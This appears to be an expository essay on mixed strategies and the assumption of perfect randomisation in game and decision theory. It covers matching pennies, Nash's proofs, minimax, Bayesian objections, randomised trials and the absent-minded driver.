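# Mixed strategies and the assumption of perfect randomisation in models of rational agents

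## Mixed strategies and what perfect randomisation assumes

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions. A player who follows one chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities, as a tax authority does when it draws lots to decide whose returns to audit. Game theorists rely on mixed strategies because many games have no stable solution without them. They usually assume that players can randomise perfectly, which means acting on any such distribution exactly, without effort or expense, independently of the other players and without anyone foreseeing the result. These conditions can fail separately. The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, in which a player who mixes in equilibrium has no positive reason to do so.

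### Uneven matching pennies

Two players each hold a penny and show one side of it at the same moment. If both show heads, the row player wins 2 from the column player. If both show tails, she wins 1. If the sides differ, neither player wins anything. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

| | Column player: heads | Column player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: heads | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
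| Row player: tails | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

A pure strategy is a definite action, which in this game is heads or tails. In a game with several moves, it is a complete plan that names one action for every situation in which the player may have to act. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and a pure strategy is the special case in which one of those probabilities is 1.

Games with several moves also allow another way of mixing. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) solves a simplified three-player poker game as an illustration. Each player holds one card, high or low, and may have to decide whether to open the betting and later whether to call another player's bet. A player with a mixed strategy draws one complete plan before the deal and follows it to the end. A player with a behaviour strategy has a separate probability for each decision point (opening on a high card, opening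 on a low one, calling on a low one) and makes a fresh draw whenever she reaches one. Nash preferred behaviour strategies because different mixed strategies can produce the same actions with the same frequencies in every situation. The two kinds of mixing achieve the same results for a player who remembers everything she has seen and done, but may not for a player who forgets.

The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much each player values an outcome and need not equal the money at stake. A player's expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard theory assumes that players prefer whatever has the higher expected utility. Osborne (2004) points out in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that this allows any attitude to risk. For example, someone who assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to three outcomes will prefer getting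 the middle one for certain to any gamble between the other two that offers less than a 90% chance of the best.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Uneven matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of the four cells one player would gain by switching. If both players show heads, the column player loses 2 and would do better with tails. If he shows tails while the row player shows heads, she gets nothing and would switch to tails. If both show tails, he loses 1 and would switch to heads. If he shows heads while she shows tails, she would switch to heads.

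Let the row player show heads with probability p and the column player with probability q. Showing heads earns her 2q on average, since she gains only when he also shows heads, and showing tails earns her 1 − q. Heads is better for her if q is above 1/3, tails if q is below 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 they are equally good. His average loss is 2p from heads and 1 − p from tails, and these are equal at p = 1/3. If q were anything other than 1/3, she would choose one side for certain, he would respond with the opposite side for certain, and she would want to switch. The same reasoning rules out any p other than 1/3. In the only equilibrium, each player therefore shows heads with probability 1/3. Both show heads one time in nine and both show tails four times in nine, so the row player's expected gain is 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 2/3.

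### Linearity and the indifference puzzle

For any p and q, the row player's expected utility is

p × 2q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

With q fixed, her expected utility is a weighted average of her expected utilities from heads and tails, with weights p and 1 − p. Plotted against p, it is a straight line, which is what game theorists mean when they call expected utility linear in the probabilities. If the line slopes, its highest point is at one end, so the only best response is a pure strategy. A mixture can be a best response only if the line is flat, in which case every value of p does equally well. Osborne proves more generally that, in an equilibrium of a game with finitely many actions, all the actions a player uses with positive probability have the same expected utility for her, and no unused action has a higher one.

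When q is 1/3, the row player gets 2/3 from heads, tails or any mixture of them, yet the equilibrium requires her to show heads with probability exactly 1/3. If she moved to 1/2, her payoff would stay the same as long as the column player kept his strategy. But he would then do best to show tails every time, so the two would no longer be in equilibrium. Osborne writes that players in such an equilibrium "lack a positive incentive" to choose their equilibrium strategies.

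In a mixed strategy equilibrium, each player's payoffs determine the other player's probabilities. In their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) describe a soldier on night guard who may sleep and an officer who may inspect. With the payoffs in their example, the soldier sleeps half the time in equilibrium. If the punishment for sleeping is harsher, the soldier sleeps just as often and the officer inspects less often. A large enough reward to the officer for catching him reduces the soldier's sleeping to one time in ten.

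Osborne is explicit that the equilibrium conditions only describe a pattern that nobody has a reason to leave, and that players do not choose their probabilities to keep their opponents indifferent. Having no reason to leave a pattern is weaker than having a reason to adopt it, and people who played uneven matching pennies did not adopt it. Osborne and Rubinstein report that 65 per cent of 2,049 row players chose heads, about twice the equilibrium rate, while 82 per cent of 1,780 column players chose tails. Against those column players, heads earned an average of 0.36 and tails 0.82, so most row players had picked the worse side, perhaps because heads offered the larger prize.

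The puzzle depends on linearity, which in turn depends on the assumption that players maximise expected utility. Osborne describes experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. Many subjects prefer $2 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $10 million, an 89 per cent chance of $2 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $10 million to an 11 per cent chance of $2 million. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences. However, the choices were hypothetical, and subjects seldom show this pattern when they play for real money in amounts a laboratory can afford. Most game theorists have kept the assumption, so they still face the puzzle.

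### Why Nash's existence proof needs mixed strategies

The main reason to tolerate the puzzle is Nash's (1950) proof, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix. His proof uses fixed points of the function that assigns, to each combination of strategies, all the combinations in which every player gives a best response to it. A fixed point of this function is a combination that belongs to its own output. The strategies in such a combination are best responses to one another, so the combination is an equilibrium.

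With pure strategies alone, uneven matching pennies has four combinations, and the function moves each of them to the next cell of the circuit described above, so none is a fixed point. With mixed strategies, every pair of values for p and q is a point in a solid square, and the four pure combinations are its corners. The row player's best response still jumps from tails to heads as q rises past 1/3, but at 1/3 every mixture is a best response, and those mixtures bridge the jump. Nash could then apply a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani. On a solid shape like this square, a function that returns sets must have a fixed point if its graph has no breaks and each set contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The proof therefore relies on the same indifference that makes a mixed equilibrium puzzling.

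In his 1951 paper Nash replaced this argument with one based on Brouwer's theorem, which says that any continuous function from such a shape into itself has a fixed point. He defined a rule by which each player shifts probability towards any pure strategy that would do better than her current mixture, in proportion to the gain. Suppose p and q both start at 1/2. The row player's mixture earns 0.75 and heads would earn 1, so the rule adds the 0.25 difference to the weight on heads and rescales the weights to sum to one, which raises p to 0.6. In the same step q falls to 0.4. Because the rule is continuous, there must be a pair of mixtures that it leaves unchanged, and it leaves a pair unchanged only if no pure strategy offers either player a gain. In this game that pair is p = q = 1/3. The theorem proves that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show that players who keep adjusting will reach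 it.

### The six claims inside perfect randomisation

Nash's theorem delivers a point in a space of probabilities. For a player to act on that point, six further things have to hold.

1. Any real-valued probability is available to her, even an irrational one of the kind that turns up in Nash's poker game.
2. The players' draws are independent, so that the chance of any pair of actions is the product of the two separate chances. Frequencies alone do not secure this. If each player shows heads a third of the time but some hidden link connects the draws, the row player's average gain can lie anywhere from 1/3, when the two never show heads together, to 4/3, when they always match.
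3. Nobody can predict the draw. The column player may know that she shows heads with probability 1/3 and still be unable to profit from it. If he knows which side is coming, he shows the other one and she wins nothing.
4. Randomising costs nothing. In equilibrium heads, tails and every mixture are worth the same 2/3 to her, so even a tiny cost of mixing would make a pure strategy strictly better.
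5. The player carries out whatever action the draw selects. Once the die has come up heads she still has to show heads, and a player who reconsiders at that moment, or whose hand slips, is no longer playing the distribution she chose.
6. The mixture counts as one of her options. Strictly, the equilibrium belongs to what Osborne and Rubinstein call the mixed extension of the game, in which each player chooses among all the probability distributions over her actions. Players with no source of chance to draw on are left with the original four cells, and there no equilibrium exists.

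### Causes, evidence and predictors

Some of the arguments over these claims come from decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should rank acts by what she expects them to cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should rank acts by how good she expects the outcome to be, given that she performs them. If an act is a sign of something good but does nothing to bring it about, that is a reason to perform the act under EDT but not under CDT.

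The two theories give different recommendations when the agent faces a predictor, someone or something that accurately forecasts her choice and acts on the forecast before she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard case, Newcomb's problem. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would also take a second box containing a visible $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes because her choice cannot change their contents, while EDT recommends taking only the opaque box because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Her position would be different if she could toss a coin that the predictor cannot foresee, and whether she may do so depends on which of the six claims hold for her.

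Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the conventional interpretation of a "strategy" is inconsistent with how theorists use the term. There are four competing views of mixed strategies. The first is that players really do randomise, so that others cannot anticipate and exploit their choices. The second is that a single reasoner never needs to randomise, because some definite action always does at least as well as any mixture. The third is that nobody needs to randomise, and the probabilities describe either what players believe about one another or differences between players that an observer cannot see. The fourth is that exact mixing is an idealisation, which actual behaviour only approximates, with small errors and limited randomness.

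## Randomising as a deliberate act of protection

Taken literally, a mixed strategy means that a player consults a chance device and acts on the result. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, noted that theorists had usually pictured a coin or a roulette wheel, an "objective" device whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The case for using one is that it protects the player from being predicted. In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit her choice if he works it out in advance, which he cannot do if she does not yet know it herself.

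The idea of randomising for protection is as old as game theory. The HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956* credits Borel, a French mathematician who wrote on games in the 1920s, with the concept of a mixed strategy. He could not prove the central theorem about mixed strategies, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds it credible that von Neumann worked independently of Borel, as he claimed. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented mixing as a way for a player to hide her intentions from her opponent.

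### The minimax theorem

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in uneven matching pennies. Von Neumann asked how much each player could guarantee herself if her opponent knew her strategy before choosing his own, which the rules forbid.

Suppose first that the players have only pure strategies. If the column player knows which side the row player will show, he can leave her with nothing, so her security level, the most she can guarantee herself, is 0. If instead she knows his choice, she wins 2 when he shows heads and 1 when he shows tails, so the lowest limit he can set on her winnings is 1. Anything between 0 and 1 is possible, depending on which player can predict the other.

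Von Neumann closed this gap by letting each player choose a set of probabilities and then draw a numbered lot from an urn. The table gives the row player's average winnings from four strategies.

| Row player's strategy | If he shows heads | If he shows tails | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

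She is guaranteed only the smaller of her two averages, 2p and 1 − p. The smaller one is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2/3. The column player can hold her to that average, whatever she does, by showing heads with probability 1/3.

The minimax theorem is that these two figures coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, provided the players may mix. If h(x, y) is the row player's expected gain when she uses mixture x and he uses mixture y, then

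max over x of min over y of h(x, y) = min over y of max over x of h(x, y).

The left side is the most she can guarantee, and the right side is the least he can hold her to. So a player who uses her security strategy loses nothing if her opponent learns the probabilities. Only the result of the draw has to stay secret. However, the guarantee applies to her average payoff, not to each play. If he shows heads, she still wins nothing two times in three.

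In zero-sum games the mixtures that give this guarantee are also the equilibrium mixtures, but in other games the two can differ. Suppose the column player loses only 1 when both show heads, while the row player's winnings stay as they were. To keep him indifferent in equilibrium, she must now show heads half the time. He still shows heads a third of the time, so she expects 2/3. But her equilibrium mixture guarantees her only 1/2, while showing heads a third of the time guarantees 2/3. A player who wants protection has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture here. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that outside zero-sum games a player who maximises her minimum gain may harm both herself and her opponent.

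### What the opponent knows when he moves

If the column player sees the row player's value of p before he moves, any pure strategy earns her 0 and the right mixture earns her 2/3. Randomising is strictly better for her because her choice of p affects what he does. Game theorists call a mixture chosen under these conditions a Stackelberg mixed strategy. Conitzer (2016) observes that it is also an equilibrium strategy in a larger sequential game, in which she commits first and he replies. The opponent may have to give up some payoff to observe p, which complicates the analysis.

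The player who randomises must also obey the draw. Once her opponent has seen that p is 1/3 and committed to a choice, she would rather show tails if she expects tails from him, whatever she has drawn. If he could foresee that she would do this, randomising would no longer protect her.

Opponents can learn a player's distribution over strategies without spying. Zollman describes a poker player who settles on one strategy at the start of her career and keeps to it, which gives everyone else time to learn it and respond. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives an example from outside games. A government agency assessing a medical trial usually knows how the researchers assigned patients to treatments before it decides whether to accept the result. An agency looking for flaws may reject any non-random assignment, so the researchers have a reason to randomise even if they believe another design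 would teach them more.

An opponent who cannot observe the player's choice may still guess it by out-thinking the player. Icard illustrates this with a penalty kick. A goalkeeper who has seen the kicker go right three times expects right again, then suspects that the kicker has foreseen this and will go left, then suspects that the kicker has foreseen that too. Neither has a reason to stop at any particular step, and whoever reasons one step further wins.

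Whether the row player should randomise depends partly on how well her opponent can predict her. Suppose that in uneven matching pennies he correctly forecasts the side she settles on with probability a, and shows the side opposite to his forecast. Settling on heads then earns her 2(1 − a) on average, compared with 2/3 from the mixture, so the mixture is better only if he is right more than two times in three. If he does no better than a coin toss, heads earns her 1. Even if his forecasts are highly accurate, she has a reason to mix only if she should treat them as varying with her choice. CDT and EDT disagree about whether she should, since her choice does not cause the forecast.

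Zollman recounts a professional poker match in which Annie Duke faced Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her approach. She stopped trying to outguess him, adopted a strategy that limited her greatest possible loss, and won. One match is weak evidence that the strategy caused her win, but her reason for adopting it did not depend on knowing how Seidel interpreted her play.

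If the opponent knows nothing about the row player's choice and cannot anticipate it, she needs only an estimate of q, the probability that he will show heads. Her expected utility is linear in p, so some pure strategy does at least as well as any mixture. A row player who knew how often the column players in Osborne and Rubinstein's data chose tails would have done best to show tails every time. The security mixture would have lowered her expected payoff by about 0.15 a game, in return for protection she did not need. Kjeldsen reports the related criticism that minimax is too defensive, since it identifies the best a player can do in the worst possible case. A strict gain from randomising is therefore clear only where the opponent learns the distribution before he moves.

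### The objection from indifference and three replies

The indifference puzzle is also an objection to the literal reading. If the column player keeps to his equilibrium mixture, the row player has no reason to use a chance device. Anyone who defends mixing as protection has to explain what the row player is protecting herself against, since this opponent is not trying to exploit her.

Luce and Raiffa answered in their 1957 textbook that mixed strategies do not "permit us to fall prey to our human frailty" (quoted by Icard). A player may doubt her estimate of q, or suspect that her opponent is shrewder than she is, and a guarantee of 2/3 holds whether or not she is right. Wanting such a guarantee is sensible, but Zollman points out that expected utility theory requires an agent only to maximise expected utility, so an argument from safety needs some further principle. Without one, the player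 has to express her doubts as probabilities, and if those probabilities do not depend on what she chooses, a pure strategy will again do at least as well.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, took this last step for games in general. On their subjective view of probability, a player forms her own probabilities for what the others will do and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. The distinction between zero-sum and other games, on which the minimax theorem depends, then seems unimportant, and whether a game is played once or repeatedly seems more important than game theorists had supposed. Their position draws on a general Bayesian argument that a lone decision maker never needs to randomise.

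Harsanyi (1982) replied in the same journal that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. Game theory's solution concepts are meant to describe rational action among players who all expect one another to be rational, and a player who knows that her opponent is rational should use that knowledge in forming her probabilities. He added that even players who do not expect complete rationality can use the theory as a guide to reasonable expectations.

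Harsanyi has a good answer to the objection that equilibrium is irrelevant to a player who has her own probabilities for what her opponent will do, but it gives less support to the idea that players literally randomise. If the row player reasons as he recommends, she should expect the column player to show heads with probability 1/3. That belief leaves her indifferent between her own options, so she still has no reason to randomise.

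Much later, Reny and Robson (2004) did supply such a reason in a reply, *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. They suppose that each player attaches some probability to the opponent finding out her mixed strategy. This probability is private and differs from one type of player to another.

Uneven matching pennies shows why even a small fear of discovery matters. Suppose the row player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the column player will discover p and choose his best response to it. Otherwise she expects him to show heads with probability q. Her expected utility is

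0.1 × min(2p, 1 − p) + 0.9 × [2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

If q is 1/3, the second term is 0.6 whatever she does, and the first is largest when p is 1/3, so the equilibrium mixture is now strictly better than every alternative. It remains so for any q between about 0.26 and 0.37, because within that range she would lose more by changing p if he discovered it than she could gain if he didn't. The risk of discovery therefore gives her a reason to choose the equilibrium mixture even if she isn't certain that he is playing exactly 1/3.

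Fear of discovery sometimes favours a definite choice over mixing. Two people who want to meet but cannot communicate both benefit if one discovers where the other is going, so a player who expects to be discovered should choose a definite place. The equilibrium probabilities can still arise in such a game, because players who differ in how likely they think discovery is choose different places. Reny and Robson prove that, apart from exceptional cases, this construction can approximate any equilibrium of a two-player game that satisfies a technical condition called regularity, with almost every type of player strictly preferring what she does. They therefore interpret an equilibrium mixture as partly one player's deliberate randomising and partly the other's uncertainty about which randomisation she will use. A player actually randomises whenever the actions used in equilibrium include a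 cycle of best responses, as they do in uneven matching pennies.

This is the best available defence of the literal reading, but it depends on adding a small probability that the opponent learns the distribution, so a player who is certain that this will not happen remains indifferent.

### Whether protection requires a chance device

In a paper for a volume honouring the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, Zollman asks when a rational agent should regard randomising as strictly better than every alternative, and he finds few such cases. He defines a mixed strategy as a choice to be less certain of one's own action than one could be, and he argues that in games this uncertainty is usually a by-product. Her opponent's uncertainty protects the player, and she would be just as safe if she knew what she would do but could keep him guessing. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic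 Situations* make the same point about D-Day, when the Allies' choice between Calais and Normandy had to be unpredictable to the Germans but not to the Allies themselves.

Zollman's main example is a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts $1 in the pot. The responder has a card numbered between 0 and 1, which both players can see. The bettor has a hidden card, with every number in that range equally likely, and may bet $2 or check, which means betting nothing. If she bets, the responder may match the bet or fold. If she checks or he matches, the higher card wins. When the visible card is 1/2, the bettor should bet on every higher card and bluff on half of the lower ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, and the responder, who must risk $2 to win $4, is indifferent between matching and folding.

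She could toss a fair coin every time she holds a low card, or she could bluff on every card below 1/4 and check on every card from 1/4 to 1/2. With the second rule, she knows exactly what she will do with each card. Because the random deal determines whether she bluffs, the responder faces the same odds as with the coin, even if he has learned her rule.

Matching pennies has no hidden card, so a player who does not want to use a coin must find some other private fact to base her choice on. Zollman reports that poker writers suggest basing the choice on details such as how much money an opponent has or how long one has been at the table. An opponent can observe many of these details himself, but he will struggle to learn the rule if he does not know which ones matter. A coin is safer in this respect because he cannot learn how it will land by studying it.

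Neither method protects a player whose opponent can read the decision itself. In poker, a "tell" is a mannerism that reveals a bluff. If a player with a tell tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff, her tell reveals the result. Tossing the coin again wouldn't help, because the tell would reveal the new result too.

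## Whether a single agent ever gains by randomising

Many decisions involve no opponent. Icard describes a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction. Stopping wastes time and fuel, and driving through risks a fine if a patrol is hiding nearby. Suppose stopping costs her 1.1 units of utility, a fine would cost 20, and she puts the chance of a patrol at 10 per cent. Driving through costs her 2 on average, so she should stop. If she tosses a fair coin instead, her expected cost is 1.55, halfway between the two, and a biased coin would give another figure between 1.1 and 2.

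Cases like this support the Bayesian argument that a lone decision maker never needs to randomise, which underlies Kadane and Larkey's view of games. The argument is valid, but it assumes that she has a single probability for each state of the world and can carry out every definite plan she might want to follow. An agent with a poor memory often can't carry out all such plans.

### The argument from averages

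Let p(s) be the probability that the agent gives to a state of the world s, and U(a, s) the utility of act a in that state. The expected utility of a definite act is

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × U(a, s).

Now suppose she lets a chance device choose for her, and it selects act a with probability δ(a). If the state does not depend on what she chooses or how she chooses it, the value of this mixture is

V(δ) = Σₛ p(s) × [Σₐ δ(a) × U(a, s)] = Σₐ δ(a) × EU(a).

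The second step only changes the order of the sums. As with the row player's heads and tails, the mixture's value is a weighted average of the values of the acts in it, so it cannot exceed the value of the best act. The agent may toss a coin to break an exact tie, but any other way of breaking it would work equally well.

Icard extends the result beyond expected utility. It holds for any value function that is convex, which means that for any two strategies δ₁ and δ₂ and any r between 0 and 1,

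V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂).

The condition is that a mixture of two strategies is never worth more than the average of their values. Under expected utility, the two are equal. Anyone who claims a strict gain from randomising must therefore find a value function that violates the condition and explain why a rational agent would have it.

Several conditions might allow a single agent to gain by randomising. The state may depend on her choice, as it seems to when a predictor has forecast that choice. She may also value a lottery for its own sake, for instance because it is fair, but Icard sets such cases aside. More interestingly, she may have no single probability for each state, or her memory may limit the plans she can follow.

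Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out the standard axioms of Bayesian decision theory, thought that the need for randomisation "presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people", or else in the fact that an investigation usually concerns more than one person. The physicist E. T. Jaynes claimed that for every randomised method there is a non-randomised one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. The algebra supports only the weaker claim that some non-randomised method does at least as well, and only for methods the agent can carry out.

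### Randomised experiments

The argument is awkward for statisticians, because researchers who test a drug usually choose at random which patients receive it. Icard gives a small example in which they should not leave everything to chance. A trial has four participants, and the researcher is certain that, apart from the drug, only one attribute, which two of them share, could affect the outcome. She should put one person with the attribute in each group. Four of the six ways to divide the participants into a treatment pair and a control pair do this, and she may choose among those four at random. If she chooses at random from all six, there is a one in three chance that both people with the attribute end up in the same group, and then she cannot separate its effect from the drug's.

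Researchers seldom know which attributes matter. Ronald Fisher made the classic case for randomised trials in 1935, arguing that nobody could list all the differences between participants that might affect a result. Random assignment balances even the unlisted differences on average, and the balance improves with more participants. A Bayesian replies that the researcher should express her ignorance of these differences as probabilities. Given those probabilities, she will expect some non-random assignment to teach her at least as much as a random one. *Randomization and the design of experiments* (1985) criticises randomisation on these grounds and offers a Bayesian analysis of design instead.

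The statistician Lucien Le Cam found it "very curious" that a theory should tell people not to randomise. In remarks reprinted in *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), he complained that Bayesian claims tend to undo classical statisticians' years of advice to guard against selection bias and one's own subconscious prejudices at the design stage.

Randomising does help protect a researcher from her own prejudice. When several assignments look equally informative, the Bayesian argument allows her to pick any of them. *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982), a Stanford dissertation, observes that assignments which look alike "on paper" may still differ underneath, and that a random draw prevents those differences from influencing which one she picks. If she went by feel, she might give the drug to the patients who looked stronger. Any rule unconnected with the patients' health would protect her, including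 alphabetical order if she could be sure that names have nothing to do with health. She can be more confident that a chance device is unconnected with their health.

An agent has a stronger reason to randomise when other people are involved. Icard takes from a 1990 paper by Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld a distinction between experiments to learn, in which one person wants the most informative result for herself, and experiments to prove, in which she wants to convince somebody else. A medical trial submitted to a suspicious government agency is an experiment to prove. In *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) therefore reject the idea that randomisation has no value for statistics, which they attribute to a naive application of the theory.

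Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, argues that even a Bayesian should accept that randomisation is necessary in certain trials where blinding matters. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is receiving the drug. If they could work this out from a pattern in the assignments, their expectations might affect the results, and the state of the world would then depend on how the researcher assigned the treatments. In each of these cases the researcher either faces a tie or has to account for what other people know, so none of them refutes the convexity argument.

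### An urn with an unknown share of red

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the share of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. She can bet on either colour, and wins 100 units if a ball of that colour comes out. A Bayesian would assign a probability to red and bet accordingly. But the agent may feel she has no grounds for choosing one probability over another, and may value each bet by the lowest expected payoff compatible with what she knows. Each bet is then worth 30 to her, because the share of either colour could be as low as 0.3.

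If she lets a fair coin choose the colour, and the share of red is r, her expected payoff is

1/2 × 100r + 1/2 × 100(1 − r) = 50.

The unknown r has dropped out, so even her worst case is 50. Mixing helps because the urns that are bad for a bet on red are good for a bet on black. Her value function is not convex, and the coin raises her security level just as mixing does in uneven matching pennies. However, unlike an opponent's choice, the urn's contents do not change in response to her plans.

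The usual reply is that she will face the old bet again once the coin has landed. Whether the result is red or black, she will hold a bet on that colour, which by her own standard is worth 30. So before the toss she would pay 15 units to use the coin, knowing that either result would leave her with a bet she valued no more than the one she could have had for nothing. She would also refuse 45 for the gamble before the toss and accept 35 for it a moment later. Tossing the coin again would look attractive for the same reason, and would leave her in the same position.

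The two figures come from doing the calculation in different orders. If she averages over the coin and then looks for the worst urn, she gets 50. If she looks for the worst urn after each result of the coin and then averages, she gets 30. To justify the higher figure, she has to judge the whole plan before the toss and then keep to it, just as a player is required to carry out whatever the draw selects. Hedging also lowers the expected payoff for anyone who thinks one colour is more likely. An agent who thinks red has a probability of 0.6 expects 60 from betting on red, but only 50 from tossing the coin.

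Icard's first rationale for randomising, which does not require a worst-case rule, is that an agent sometimes has to act before she has formed any probabilities or worked out what they imply. If the best-looking option she knows of at that point involves randomising, she should take it. A goalkeeper or a penalty taker with a fraction of a second to decide may be in this position. So may a diner who wants to balance dishes she knows are good against dishes she has never tried, and so orders each dish with a probability that reflects how good she expects it to be. An ideal Bayesian would work out the best sequence of meals in advance and not need to randomise, but solving such problems exactly is usually impractical.

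Icard calls this rationale "banal but unassailable". Jaynes could have accepted it, since it supports randomising only as a stopgap for people who have run out of time, and more thought might always turn up something better.

A designer with unlimited time might still want to build randomness into a machine if it made hard problems quicker to solve. Icard finds little support for this in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Researchers in the field often count a problem as feasible if some program answers it with 99 per cent accuracy in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Most believe, though they have no proof, that deterministic programs can feasibly solve every problem that randomising programs can. They hold a similar belief about programs whose memory may grow slowly with the input, but not about programs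 whose memory is fixed.

### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a driver in a bar planning her journey home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when she reaches one she will not remember whether she has already passed the other.

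She has only two pure strategies, because she cannot plan to act differently at junctions that she cannot tell apart. If she always exits she gets 0, and if she always continues she gets 1. Now suppose that she takes a coin with her and tosses it at every junction, so that she continues with probability p each time. She reaches home if she continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if she continues twice, so her expected utility is

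4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

| Probability of continuing | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The expression is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin is better than the best pure plan. The driver strictly gains by randomising, even though she has no opponent, knows all the payoffs and has no uncertainty when she makes her plan.

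Her gain depends on tossing afresh at each junction. If she instead drew one complete plan at the bar, with probability 2/3 of "always continue", her expected utility would be only 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. Such a draw is a mixed strategy, so the convexity argument applies to it. Tossing at each junction is a behaviour strategy. Its probability of continuing enters the calculation twice, so her expected utility is a quadratic function of that probability.

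Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who remembers at each decision everything she has observed and done. For every strategy of one kind, she has a strategy of the other kind that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the other players do. Kuhn's theorem therefore extends the Bayesian argument to players with perfect recall who randomise as they go along. Their behaviour is equivalent to a single draw among definite plans, and at least one of those plans must do as well as the average.

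The theorem fails for the driver because neither of her pure strategies has her continue at one junction and exit at the next, which is the only way home. No mixture of the two therefore ever takes her home, but tossing the coin at each junction does on two trips in nine.

Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that a single agent can strictly gain from a behaviour strategy only if she is absent-minded, meaning that she may reach the same decision twice on one journey without knowing it. Ordinary forgetfulness is not enough. If each decision comes up at most once, her expected utility is linear in the probabilities she uses there, so she can replace the random choice with the best definite action and lose nothing. Repeating this for every decision gives a pure strategy at least as good as the original. Conversely, for any problem that does involve absent-mindedness,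 some payoffs make randising strictly better, such as a prize for an outcome that requires her to act one way on her first visit and another way on her second.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three independent properties: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. The driver lacks the third property. A driver who could count junctions would gain nothing by randomising. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers only games in which players always know how many actions have been taken so far, and notes that this excludes absent-mindedness.

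A driver who could use the coin as a reminder would also gain nothing by tossing it. If she moved it from one pocket to the other at the first junction, she would know where she was at the second, get home every time and earn 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids to memory, so their driver can carry a randomising device but not a note. The example is more natural on Isbell's reading, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests. Head office may have to give identical instructions to staff who act at different times and cannot communicate, and it may do better by telling them to toss coins than by telling them all to do the same thing.

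### What the driver should believe at a junction

Piccione and Rubinstein were less interested in the value of the coin than in whether the driver would keep to her plan. If she continues with probability 2/3, she reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, then, three in five of the junctions she comes to are first junctions. If she believes on reaching one that it is the first with probability 3/5, and reconsiders what p to use from there on, her expected utility is

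3/5 × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + 2/5 × [4(1 − p) + p].

This is largest at p = 1/3, where she expects 1.8, compared with 1.6 if she keeps to 2/3. She would therefore like to exit twice as often as she planned, although she knew in the bar that she would reach a junction and has learned nothing since. The only plan she would not want to revise at a junction is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, so a driver who insisted on it would lose part of the gain from randomising.

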